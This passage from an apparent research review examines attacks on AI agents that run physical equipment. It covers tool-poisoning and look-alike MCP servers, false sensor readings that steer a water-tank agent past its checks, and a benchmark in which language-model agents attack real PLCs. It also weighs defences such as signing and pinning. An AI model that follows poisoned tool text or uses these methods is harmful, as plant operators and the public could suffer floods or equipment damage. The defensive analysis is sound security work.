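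The filter raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary commands, but each named only one zone. A legitimate request to carry something from zone A to zone B would trigger the rule against naming both. The filter also doesn't check the laser data, and a filter designed to detect commands would probably not block a plausible false fact.

To protect the team of kitchen robots, Nagaraja and colleagues planned each robot's actions in a separate model call. The false notice then affected only the robot that received it in all ten runs, five with two robots and five with three. Ten runs are too few to show that the defence stops the spread, since a true rate of 25% would still produce ten runs without any spread about 6% of the time. The team also tested a notice written to get past this defence, which presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food. In one of five runs, it affected the second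 robot through the memory that the robots still shared.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The studies use the term "attack success rate" for different measurements, and they give the attacker different kinds of access.

| Study | Where the false information entered | What carried out the plan | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Signs in pictures, or printed signs for the car | A drone simulator and a small robot car; nothing in tests on stored pictures | The model gave the attacker's chosen answer |
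| Samarakoon and colleagues | A printed note in a photograph | Nothing | The planned object and basket matched the attacker's goal |
| Dorzhiev | Text, a speech transcript or laser data | A simulated robot | The robot made the attacker's chosen movement |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | The text description of the scene | Three simulators and a humanoid robot | The plan adopted the attacker's goal; separately, the final state matched it |
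| Nagaraja and colleagues | The task instruction or list of observations | Simulated kitchen robots | The share of harmful steps that the robots completed |
| Steinberg and Gal | A speech transcript | Nothing | The model chose to stop |

A rate of 50% in the kitchen study could mean that every run produced one of two harmful actions, or that half the runs produced both. In most of the other studies, the same rate would mean that half the trials succeeded completely.

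The choice of attacks also affects the average. GPT-4o's 27% rate in the fruit experiment includes five label-like notes that never worked. For the five notes that claimed authority, its average was 72%, close to the 71% that Burbano and colleagues report for the same model in the landing task. The similar rates are not evidence that the attacks are equally strong, because the fruit notes were written by hand, while an optimiser produced the landing sign using the model's own answers.

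Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable because the models receive the same inputs, but they still do not establish a general ranking by safety. One note that told the robot to pick up a carrot instead of a fruit succeeded every time with Gemini under two of the three commands, but never with GPT-4o or Qwen. Ma and colleagues suggest that manipulations of the surroundings can remain effective across different models and software updates. In the fruit experiment, some notes worked on all three models, such as one presented as an operator's override, but many others worked on only one or two.

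## How does a compromised tool server steer an agent?

Text from a tool server reaches the model much more easily than words on a sign, which affect a robot only if its camera captures them. The host routinely copies the server's text into the model's context. An attacker can publish a useful server and wait for engineers to connect it, or take over one they already use.

### Software flaws and misleading text

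Many warnings about MCP servers concern ordinary software flaws. In command injection, for example, a server passes unchecked input to the operating system, which runs part of it as a command. The programs that connect hosts to servers can have flaws too, such as the one Hatami and colleagues mention in mcp-remote, which has more than 437,000 downloads. Attackers can exploit such flaws without deceiving a language model, and programmers can fix them by correcting the code.

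Tool poisoning relies on the wording of a tool's description. The server's code may have no flaws, so a scan for coding errors may find nothing. Attackers can also combine tool poisoning with coding flaws. For example, an attacker who exploits command injection on the tank's data server can then rewrite its tool descriptions and falsify its results.

### Hidden instructions in the tool list

A poisoned tool description contains instructions that the user doesn't normally see, and these can steer the agent before it has called any tool. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attacks on MCP agents, credits the security company Invariant Labs with disclosing this weakness in April 2025.

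In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often such instructions work. They gave ten language models 65 everyday tasks, such as finding parks with hiking trails, and created 405 malicious tools by altering genuine ones. The tools actually ran, and an attack counted as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal in the agent's workspace, such as changing a file. Instructions in a tool's description succeeded in 20% of cases on average. The rate was zero with Llama 3.3 70B and 67% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

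In a variant called implicit tool poisoning, the poisoned tool's description leads the agent to misuse a trusted tool, and the agent never calls the poisoned tool itself. Suppose the plant connects a weather server to help the agent predict demand. The description of the server's forecast tool includes a false rule about when to use the inflow tool. When an operator asks for the current level, the agent follows the rule and calls the inflow tool on the genuine server, so a log of tool calls would show only a trusted tool.

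*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this attack. One language model writes candidate descriptions, another checks whether they look malicious, and a third simulates the target agent. The software keeps the best candidate and improves it over several rounds. The attacker must know which tools the genuine server offers, but not what users ask or how the target model works.

The researchers tested the method on 548 cases built from real servers, using nine models in 12 settings. The agent called the attacker's chosen tool in between 7.4% (Qwen3-8B) and 84.2% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of valid responses. Handwritten descriptions had achieved rates between 4.3% and 66.0%.

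Qwen3 models were more vulnerable in reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. The rate rose from 7.4% to 40.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-32B. Extra reasoning may not help if the model accepts the false rule as a premise.

Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they measured success by which tool the agent called, not by what the call did. For the tank, a call that set the inflow to its existing value would count as a success even though it changed nothing.

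### Choosing the wrong tool

When several servers offer similar tools, the model chooses between them mainly by their names and descriptions. An attacker can therefore offer a look-alike and describe it as better than the original, or as its replacement. Guo and colleagues tried this with four ordinary tools, ten times each. Agents chose the look-alike in 80% to 100% of runs when it was described as a replacement, and in 50% to 90% when the description contained only praise.

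Look-alike tools succeeded far less often in MCP Security Bench. When a tool with a similar name also returned a false error message containing instructions, the attack succeeded in 15% of cases on average. But an attack counted as a success only if the agent chose the wrong tool and then carried out the instructions, whereas Guo and colleagues mainly counted whether the agent chose the wrong tool.

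The physical effect of a look-alike tool depends on what its server can reach. A fake inflow tool on the weather server has no connection to the PLC, so it can't open the valve, but it can falsely confirm that the inflow has changed. If demand rises from 40 to 60 litres a second while the inflow stays at 40, the tank loses 1.4 m of water in an hour. The level sensors would show the fall unless the attacker controls them too.

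Guo and colleagues define a shadowing attack as one in which a tool's description changes how the agent uses another, genuine tool. Implicit tool poisoning has the same effect. This is more dangerous at the tank because the harmful command reaches the PLC through the genuine server. Hatami and colleagues instead use "shadowing" for a malicious server that impersonates a trusted server's tools.

### A false result after the call

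A tool can mislead the agent during or after a call even if its description was harmless. In the most successful attack in MCP Security Bench, a tool requested information it did not need. The attack worked in 76.5% of cases, but in the study's examples the information was only the language model's name. At a plant, disclosing that name would help an attacker prepare later attacks but would not directly operate equipment such as valves.

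Other tools in the benchmark returned instructions as part of their results. Fake user messages succeeded in 46% of cases on average, and fake error messages in 39%. GPT-5 followed them in only 0.3% and 1.3% of cases respectively, while GPT-4o-mini followed them in 92% and 65%.

GPT-5's low rates do not show that it would reject a false measurement. A model can learn to be suspicious of a command in a weather forecast, but a false water level is harder to spot because a level tool is supposed to return water levels. In the household simulator that Liu, Wang and colleagues used, false facts also changed many more plans than commands did.

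Suppose the tank's level is 4.0 m, and both inflow and demand are 40 litres a second. The agent requests the level, and the compromised data server returns 3.5 m. The agent calculates that the tank is 25 cubic metres short and raises the inflow to 90 litres a second. The surplus of 50 litres a second should make up the shortage in 500 seconds.

The server subtracts half a metre from every true reading. After four minutes the water is at 4.24 m and the agent reads 3.74 m, so the level seems to be rising as planned. By the time the agent reads 4.0 m, the water has reached the high limit of 4.5 m. The inflow command was correct for the level the agent received, and the genuine inflow tool carried it out.

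| Check | What it compares | What happens with the false level |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The server's credentials with those the plant accepts | Passes, because the attacker controls the genuine server |
| Encryption | The message received with the message sent | Passes, because the server falsified the value before sending it |
| Message format | The type and range of the value with the tool's definition | Passes, because 3.5 m is a possible level |
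| Tool description | The current text with the approved text | Passes, because the description has not changed |
| Water balance | Changes in level with the measured flows | Catches a sudden drop of 0.5 m, but not a constant error afterwards |
| Independent gauge | The reported level with a reading that bypasses the server | Shows a difference of 0.5 m |

The login shows who sent the value, and the format check shows whether software can process it. Only the last two checks compare the value with the physical state of the water. Even the water balance might not reveal an error that the attacker introduced slowly, as in the earlier drift example.

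### A change after approval

In a rug pull, a harmless server gains users' trust before its operator changes a tool's description or behaviour. An engineer who carefully inspected the server before the change may therefore still be deceived. The attack worked in eight of ten runs by Guo and colleagues.

An agent may notice little when a tool server is compromised. In a case disclosed in 2025, according to Hatami and colleagues, a malicious update made an MCP email server secretly copy every message it processed to an attacker. As described, the attack did not need to mislead the model, because the server could misuse messages it was supposed to handle. In another passage of their survey, they write that the case led to data theft in industrial environments, without describing any effect on equipment.

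A similar update to the tank's data server could copy every level reading and inflow command to an attacker, while the agent would keep working normally. The attacker could use these recordings to replay old readings or train a model to generate false ones.

Tool servers often change without obvious notice, though most of these changes may be harmless. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, a catalogue of servers, in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example by rewriting the server's description while keeping the same identifiers. It also found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name.

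A server that moves to a new host may only have changed hosting companies. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but large, active projects might have more silent changes and more findings. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a newly poisoned tool description would not appear in this comparison.

### What the success rates count

| Study | Attacks tested | Models | What counted as success | Main result |
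|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 types, 2,000 cases | 10 | The attacker's goal was met in the workspace | 40% on average |
| Li and colleagues | Implicit tool poisoning, 548 cases | 9, in 12 settings | The agent called the attacker's chosen tool | 7% to 84%, depending on the setting |
| Guo and colleagues | 31 types in four classes, with rates for 27 | Not compared | For tool choice, the agent used the malicious tool or gave the result it was meant to produce | 30% to 100%, depending on the attack |

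Guo and colleagues sort their attacks into those that come through a tool's description, those that come through outside data and tool results, those from malicious users, and those that exploit general weaknesses of language models. They ran each attack only ten times, so their percentages are imprecise. A result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

They also combine success with three other factors into a severity score for each attack. A false tool result worked in nine of ten runs but scored only 1.96, against 10 for the most severe attack, partly because the score gives lasting effects twice as many points as immediate ones. That weighting may suit an office computer, where a hidden back door can do more harm than a single wrong answer, but at the tank a single wrong answer might be enough to cause a flood.

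Zhang and colleagues' 40% is an average that gives each attack type equal weight, whether its goal is to learn a model's name or to change a file. They give a peak rate of 75.83% in their introduction, but that figure doesn't appear in their main results table. The highest model average in that table is 61%, for DeepSeek-V3.1, and some individual attacks reached 98.75%.

They conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also requires skill with tools. The pattern holds for most of the ten models, but GPT-5 is a clear exception. It completed 84% of the users' tasks, yet its attack success rate of 37% was below average. A low attack success rate alone does not make a weak model the safer choice, because a model that fails to carry out an attack may also be too unreliable to run the plant.

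### How common are poisoned and flawed servers?

Hatami and colleagues report that 5.5% of MCP servers show tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) traces this figure to a 2025 study of 1,899 open-source servers, which Kraishan attributes to Hasan and colleagues. In that sample, 5.5% is about 104 servers. The sample does not represent all MCP servers, which also include those that companies build for their own plants.

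*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found far fewer cases, with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata on only 18 servers across four registries. That is about 0.06% of the 31,058 entries it uses to calculate its rates, roughly a hundredth of the 5.5% found in the other study. Some of the 18 appear to be accidents, in which a developer mentioned another tool without realising that this could confuse a model. The difference between the studies probably reflects different definitions, detection methods and samples, and it is too large to treat 5.5% as an established rate.

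The survey also reports that 43% of tested servers had command injection flaws, but it gives no sample size or test date with the figure and does not make clear whether it came from a scanner or from manual tests. The method matters because scanners can be wrong about this type of flaw. When Kraishan checked 42 of his own scanner's command injection warnings by hand, only seven were correct. If a scanner with the same accuracy had flagged 43% of servers, only about 7% of all servers would have had a confirmed flaw.

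Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found serious weaknesses in 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Most of these servers accepted network connections without checking who was connecting. He checked the scan's accuracy for seven of its eight types of weakness, but not for tool poisoning.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers on the public internet instead of scanning code. Of those audited, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard method for granting limited access. Some may have controlled access another way, and such a test would not normally reach a plant's internal server. Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared, so any prevalence figure for public servers may be out of date within weeks.

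### What signatures and approvals can do

A digital signature on a tool definition shows that someone with the supplier's key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. Gaire and colleagues list signed definitions among the remedies for MCP, including the proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. Signatures would make it harder for an outsider to impersonate a supplier or change a description on its way to the host, but they would not stop a malicious supplier or an attacker who has stolen the supplier's key.

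Pinning protects against changes to a tool's definition after approval, even if the supplier makes them. The host stores a hash, a short value calculated from the approved definition, and recalculates it whenever it receives a new copy. If the values differ, the host withholds the tool until someone approves the new definition. At the tank, the agent could keep the inflow at its last setting while an engineer reviews the change.

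The extra work of reviewing updates should be manageable for a small set of servers. The 8,900 servers in Kraishan's comparison had published an average of 4.2 updates each over at most a year. A plant with five similar servers would have about 21 updates to review in the same period, though remote servers can also change without publishing a new version.

Tool descriptions are hard to review properly. Changing one letter changes the hash, so correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same alert as adding a hidden instruction. Automated checks can miss instructions that look like ordinary company policy. Li and colleagues found that one detector flagged at most 1% of their optimised descriptions, while another flagged 22% or 31%, depending on the model it used.

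Signing or pinning a tool's description doesn't show what the server's code does. The malicious email update could have left every tool description unchanged. If the server runs on the plant's own computers, engineers can also pin the version of its code and inspect updates before installing them, but delaying every update also delays security fixes. If the server is remote, the supplier can change its code without the plant seeing the change.

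The MCP specification leaves much of this to the people who build hosts. It recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but this helps only if the application shows them the call and they can recognise it as harmful. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents read, copied and rewrote files without confirmation, but had to ask before deleting one. A plant's host could make a similar mistake by asking for confirmation before stopping a pump but not before doubling the inflow. The specification also requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but this doesn't help with a false reading from a trusted one.

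Narrow credentials limit what a compromised server can do directly. The weather server needs no access to the PLC, and the server that reads the level sensors needs no permission to change the inflow. Implicit tool poisoning gets around these limits because the attacker uses the agent's permissions instead of the server's. The plant's operators therefore also have to limit the agent's permissions, for example by removing its access to the inflow tool while the agent is only preparing a report.

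Running each server in isolation stops one from reading another's files or passwords. But if the host still puts all their tool descriptions into one context, a poisoned description from one server can affect how the agent uses another's tools. To prevent this, the host also has to keep the servers' text apart, for example by giving a weather server to a separate agent that can return only a number. More elaborate designs keep untrusted data out of action planning altogether.

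Filtering suspicious tool interactions has a cost as well. Zhang and colleagues tested one filter, a language model trained to recognise risky exchanges. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 57% to 49%. They combine the two in a measure of resilience,

share of tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate).

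On average, this measure rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%, and for GPT-5 it fell from 53% to 47%. It gives similar weight to a missed task and a successful attack. For the tank, an engineer would have to weigh a delayed change in inflow against a possible flood.

### From a tool call to a physical effect

*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) demonstrated that text in a calendar could lead an assistant to operate devices in a home. This kind of attack doesn't require a compromised calendar server, because a genuine server will deliver the text of a stranger's invitation. Signing the server's tool definitions would not stop it. The equivalent at the tank is a false entry in the maintenance log, which a genuine server passes to the agent.

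MCP Security Bench tests this type of attack by placing instructions in the data that a genuine tool retrieves. Five of the ten models never followed them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 followed them in 75% of cases. The home demonstration provides evidence that such text can have a physical effect when the assistant already has permission to operate the equipment.

The success rates from the three MCP studies measure tool calls, changed files and similar results on a computer, but not setpoints, valve positions or water levels. They also don't measure how often an agent acts on a plausible but false reading, the attack that the tank's ordinary checks are least likely to catch.

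A test with a PLC would need to record the value the agent requested, the value the PLC received and the true state of the process. It would also need runs without an attack, to separate the attack's effect from the agent's normal variation. To test the protection as well as the agent, the experimenters would repeat the attack with an independent gauge connected and measure how far the water rose before the pump stopped.

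## How much of this has happened, and what stands between a wrong command and physical harm?

Criminals have used deepfakes to steal money, and intruders have destroyed industrial machinery. None of the documented incidents below involves someone deceiving an AI agent into damaging equipment. The evidence for such attacks comes from researchers' experiments and a few poorly supported claims.

### Incidents and demonstrations

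Hatami and colleagues begin their list of real incidents with a fraud in which criminals used video deepfakes of several people to persuade staff to authorise a $25 million transfer. They classify it as an attack on the user–agent surface, although in their account the criminals deceived employees rather than an AI agent, and no machinery was involved. The survey also lists a fake video of Ukraine's president and an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, but neither involves an agent or industrial equipment.

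One recent attack destroyed machinery without any reported deception. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's login details.

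The same article describes a campaign that did falsify information. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked PLCs at government facilities, water systems and energy sites in the United States. The attackers used legitimate configuration software to connect to exposed controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. An agent that took its readings from the same system could have received the same false values. The article doesn't mention an agent at any of these sites or report any physical damage from the campaign.

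Researchers have gone further under controlled conditions. Printed signs changed the decisions of a model driving a small robot car, and text in a calendar led an assistant to operate home devices. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but not how often criminals try them.

### Claims without a documented event

Hatami and colleagues also describe two events that would be much stronger evidence. In one, forged video deceived surveillance systems in smart grids, so intrusions went undetected. In the other, someone cloned the voices of vehicle control centre operators and issued false commands that altered traffic management and created safety hazards. The survey gives no date, place or organisation for either event.

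It cites two papers for the forged video. One is *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge* (Nagothu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), whose abstract discusses how to detect an attacker who replays old footage to hide the live picture. The abstract doesn't report an intrusion at a power grid, and replayed footage is not a deepfake in the narrow sense. The other paper, judging by its title, reviews threats to smart grids and ways to protect them.

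The survey cites Sadaf, Iqbal and colleagues (2023), *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, for its claim about the cloned operators. Judging by the rest of its title, that article is an overview of infrastructure, applications, security and challenges, so it would probably be a second-hand source for any incident. Without a named control centre or a date, the claim can't count as a documented event.

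Other citations in the same passage have similar problems. The survey describes attackers who hijacked companies' AI assistants, and says the case shows how attackers could take control of equipment such as robotic arms. For this it cites a 2022 survey by Owoputi and Ray, which was published before companies widely used assistants based on language models. The passage also cites a 2024 article for the claim that the malicious email server stole data from industrial sites, although that case came to light in 2025.

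None of this makes the attacks impossible. But an engineer who counted these claims as incidents would overestimate how often such attacks have succeeded.

| Event | Who or what the attacker deceived | Reported effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-call fraud | Staff | $25 million transfer | Incident, without machinery |
| False data at US sites | Operators reading their screens | Falsified displays | Incident, with no agent mentioned |
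| Israeli food producer | No deception reported | Destroyed compressors | Incident, with no agent mentioned |
| Printed signs | Model driving a small robot car | Changed driving decisions | Demonstration |
| Calendar text | Home assistant | Operation of household devices | Demonstration |
| Forged video in smart grids | Surveillance systems | Undetected intrusions | Claim with no identified event |
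| Cloned operators in vehicle control centres | Not specified | Altered traffic management | Claim with no identified event |

### How many plants let AI write to their controllers?

The CISA guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) left this question open. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Among operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection.

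Respondents were unsure about another 26%. One reason may be that these systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation supplier. According to the SANS report, no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the control system.

If each organisation has one deployment and pilots count as operational, about 10% of all organisations (26% of 37%) have AI that can write to their control systems, and up to another 10% may have it without knowing. Both shares are lower if the 26% excludes pilots. The question also covered AI systems that don't use a language model, so the share with an AI agent in the sense used here is probably smaller still.

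SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announced the results, doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how SANS recruited them, and neither does Help Net Security. The announcement thanks a sponsor and lists a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security company, as co-presenter. SANS's 2025 survey of industrial security had more than 330 respondents. If the 2026 survey was about that size, the 26% represents about 32 answers. Chance alone could then shift that figure by eight percentage points either way, even if the respondents were typical of the industry.

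One in five respondents said they had encountered deepfake-assisted social engineering aimed at site staff. According to Help Net Security, staff often approve equipment changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. The one-in-five figure counts encounters, not successful deceptions, and depends on respondents' ability to identify a fake. Since listeners are barely better than chance at detecting short clips of cloned voices, some respondents may have missed fakes and others may have mistaken genuine callers for fakes.

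The same doubt applies to the threat that respondents reported most often, malware that adapts to evade detection in OT systems. 58% said they had seen it, but only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

### Why an accepted command may have no effect

Even an attacker who can write to a PLC may fail to cause harm. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when the AI agent is the attacker, not the victim.

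The researchers connected four commercial PLCs running real control programs to computer simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heated process, a vessel with both level and temperature control, and a group of four linked tanks. The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, limited readings and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which values to change.

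Five language models each attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs in total. Each run allowed up to 100 actions and one hour. Software hidden from the agent judged the result from the recorded state of the process, so an agent could not succeed by claiming success. The researchers had also checked that the harmful conditions didn't arise without interference, and that a script with inside knowledge could produce them.

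The agents reached their goal in 75 runs (31%). In 98 runs they never read valid data from the PLC. In another 62 they changed a value that the control loop used, but did not sustain the harmful condition.

One way a valid write can fail is by changing data in the PLC's memory that the active control loop doesn't use. At the tank, for example, changing a number that appears only in a monthly report would not move the valve.

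The control program may also overwrite an attacker's value. If the attacker sets the valve position to "fully open", the program may recalculate the position a fraction of a second later and restore the correct one. A false inflow setpoint lasts longer, because the program uses the setpoint without recalculating it.

Finally, the effect may be too brief. In 40 of the 115 runs where the process stayed in an abnormal state for five seconds, the agent did not go on to sustain the full harmful condition for 30 seconds.

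With the single tank, a relevant write led to the harmful condition in 25 of 34 runs. The level counted as harmful at 85% full, but automatic recovery started only at 90%. With the four linked tanks, a relevant write led to harm in only 11 of 33 runs, because the agents had to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full.

The choice of model mattered even more. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15. The average success rate of 31% is therefore a poor measure of the risk from the most capable attacker.

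The study also has limits. The researchers made the agents' task easier by deliberately making the controllers writable and having no operators there to intervene, but harder by giving the agents no initial knowledge of the control program. The simulations did not measure damage to equipment, so "impact" here means a sustained abnormal state, such as an overfull tank, not a burst pipe.

### What changes when the agent is the victim

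An attacker who misleads the tank agent can skip much of this work, because the plant's engineers have already connected the agent to the PLC. The table compares the stages in Zhou and colleagues' study with such an attacker's position.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 | Is it an obstacle to misleading the tank agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the PLC's service | 191 | No, the agent's tools already connect to it |
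| Reading valid data | 142 | No, the agent already receives readings |
| Making a write that the PLC accepts | 141 | No, the inflow tool does this |
| Changing a value that the control loop uses | 137 | No, the inflow setpoint is such a value |
| Holding an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | Yes, the water level has to rise |
| Holding the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | Yes, the agent has to keep the inflow too high |

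The PLC will not overwrite the agent's setpoint either, because it is designed to follow it. The remaining obstacles from the study are the behaviour of the water, any protection in the control program, and the time the attack takes.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to this situation. The agents attacked software versions of the PLCs that all used the same well-known protocol, which made communication much easier. This removed the early failures, and the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. They sustained the harmful condition in only 30, because the physical process and its control program stopped the other attacks.

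That proportion doesn't carry over to a misled agent. The agents in the study watched the process and adjusted their commands to cause harm, whereas the tank agent watches the level to keep it at 4.0 m. If a false voice message persuades it to raise the inflow from 40 to 90 litres a second, the water rises by 6 cm in the first minute, the sensors report 4.06 m, and the agent can reduce the inflow again.

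The tank reaches its high limit only if the attacker deceives the agent for more than eight minutes. False readings from all three level sensors would do this, because the agent would keep adding water to correct a nonexistent shortage. An attack on readings is therefore more likely to cause lasting harm at the tank than a single false instruction, unless the instruction also tells the agent to ignore later readings.

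A slow water system gives the agent time to recover, but other equipment may not. The intruder at the food producer also dealt with each obstacle that Zhou and colleagues describe. The valves affected the compressors, and switching the valves to manual probably stopped the control program from correcting them. Locking out the operators made the attack harder to stop quickly.

An attacker who can see detailed readings has an advantage too. In 90 matched pairs of runs, when Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more information about the state of the process, the share of runs that succeeded after a relevant write rose from 44% to 64%. Plants therefore have a reason to protect the agent's stored readings even when they aren't confidential, since they could help an attacker time a deception.

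### Does the attacker still need an engineer's knowledge?

Help Net Security's article on industrial attacks argues that knowledge of the machinery is the main barrier to physical damage. One of its examples is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its developers had finished the code that spread it through USB drives, but the function meant to raise chlorine levels and water flow only added text to a file. An error in the malware's targeting check also made it delete itself.

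The article suggests that AI is lowering this barrier, and cites an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker was looking for data to steal until a language model identified a gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target. The case is limited evidence because the model then tried to guess passwords and failed, and investigators found no sign that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. Recognising a gateway also requires much less knowledge than working out which valves will destroy a compressor.

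Zhou and colleagues' results support the argument better, because their agents worked out some of the missing knowledge during the attack. Misleading an agent might reduce the knowledge needed even further. Someone who tells the tank agent that the water is low doesn't need to know how the PLC stores the inflow setpoint, because the agent's tool handles that. The attacker still needs to know which readings the agent compares and which values would look normal. A complex plant could require a lot of this knowledge, as Stuxnet's developers found when they had to falsify several sets of pressure readings.

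### Why are there so few recorded cases?

Low exposure could explain most of the absence of recorded attacks through AI agents. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. If 10% of the affected sites had AI with write access, that would be about six. The attackers at those six would also have had simpler options than deceiving the AI. In the 2026 SANS survey, 44% of respondents named devices exposed to the internet as an initial route for attacks. So a year without a recorded attack through an agent would not be surprising, even if agents had no special protection.

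Physical safeguards probably also contribute, but the evidence for their strength is mixed. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the processes and control programs stopped 62 of the 137 runs that had changed a relevant value, and the other 75 succeeded. Real plants may do better because they have operators and independent safety equipment. Network design can also help before an attacker reaches the process. The SANS Institute, discussing a 2026 report by the security company Dragos, says that the same intrusions were slower and easier to notice at sites with a defensible architecture.

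The record may also be incomplete, because a count like Waterfall's can include only the attacks that someone recognised. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) reports that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours, but that limited visibility of the physical process was among the main sources of risk. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, an article on the same survey, reports that only 12.6% of organisations could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems.

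If cases have been rare mainly because few plants connect AI to their controllers, they could become more common as more plants do so, even if attackers become no more skilled. Dragos also reports that several groups are now studying control loops and learning how to disrupt physical processes, so past counts may be a poor guide to the future. If safeguards are the main reason cases have been rare, new connections matter less, provided that engineers don't give the AI a way around those safeguards.

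It is impossible to tell from the existing figures whether safeguards are working or attacks are going undetected, because either would produce a low count. A misled agent would make detection even harder, because its log would contain a valid login, a plausible reading and a sensible response. An investigator who found an overflowing tank could easily blame a faulty sensor, and the case would never be counted as a cyberattack.

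## Can the origin of a signal be proved?

An investigator could more easily tell a faulty sensor from a compromised server if each level reading came with provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of its origin and any later changes. The same evidence would let the agent's software reject a false reading before the tank overflowed. Sensors can provide this evidence by signing their data. Other methods look for physical evidence, such as the water's response to a secret change in the inflow, or the trace the power grid leaves in a recording.

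### Signing at the sensor

Suppose the tank's first level sensor contains a small processor with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. Each minute, the sensor puts its identity, the reading, the time and a counter into a message. It hashes the message and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a public key, which matches the private key but can't produce new signatures.

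If a compromised data server changes 4.00 m to 3.50 m, the hash no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. The server could replay yesterday's message with its valid signature, but the receiver would detect the replay from the old time and counter. The server can still withhold readings, so the plant needs a rule for missing ones, such as keeping the inflow at its last confirmed value.

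Ordinary software has to verify the signatures, because a language model can't do so by reading them. That software also needs the original signed messages. If the server averages the three readings and returns "level steady at 4.0 m", no sensor has signed that sentence. A signed tool definition doesn't authenticate the result either, because the signature covers only the tool's description. The host would have to check the three signed readings and calculate the average itself.

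Some devices use a message authentication code instead of a signature. This is a short value calculated from the message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Anyone who can check the code can also forge it, so it protects the tank only if the data server does not have the key.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for signing pictures, video and sound. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to use it was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023.

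In C2PA's example, a camera records several statements, called assertions, about a photograph, including details of the camera and a hash of the image data. The camera lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim and stores the package in the picture file. The package's technical name is a manifest, and its public name is a content credential.

The validator software first examines the signature and the signer's certificate, which links the public key to that signer. It then checks the assertions, including whether the image still matches its hash. The coalition keeps a list of trusted authorities that issue certificates to signing devices and software. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for time-stamp authorities, which are outside services that confirm that a signature existed at a given time.

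A valid credential does not mean that the picture is true. Validation under the specification checks only whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not whether the provenance data are good or bad. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements.

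A picture without a credential may still be genuine. C2PA does not protect against removal of the whole manifest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file also remove it. A news site can't reject every unsigned picture, because that would exclude most genuine ones. But a plant owns its cameras, so it can require a signature on every picture and treat an unsigned one as missing.

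To prove that a picture came from a particular camera, the plant also has to control what happens to the picture after the camera signs it. Compressing the file again changes the hash, even if the picture looks the same. So either the camera has to compress the picture before signing it, or the plant has to trust the server that compresses it afterwards.

C2PA also allows looser links between a picture and its credential, such as an invisible watermark or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's content. These can survive compression, but an attacker may be able to craft a false picture that matches a genuine credential. Version 2.3 of the specification describes two methods of signing live video in segments.

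### Weaknesses in the checks

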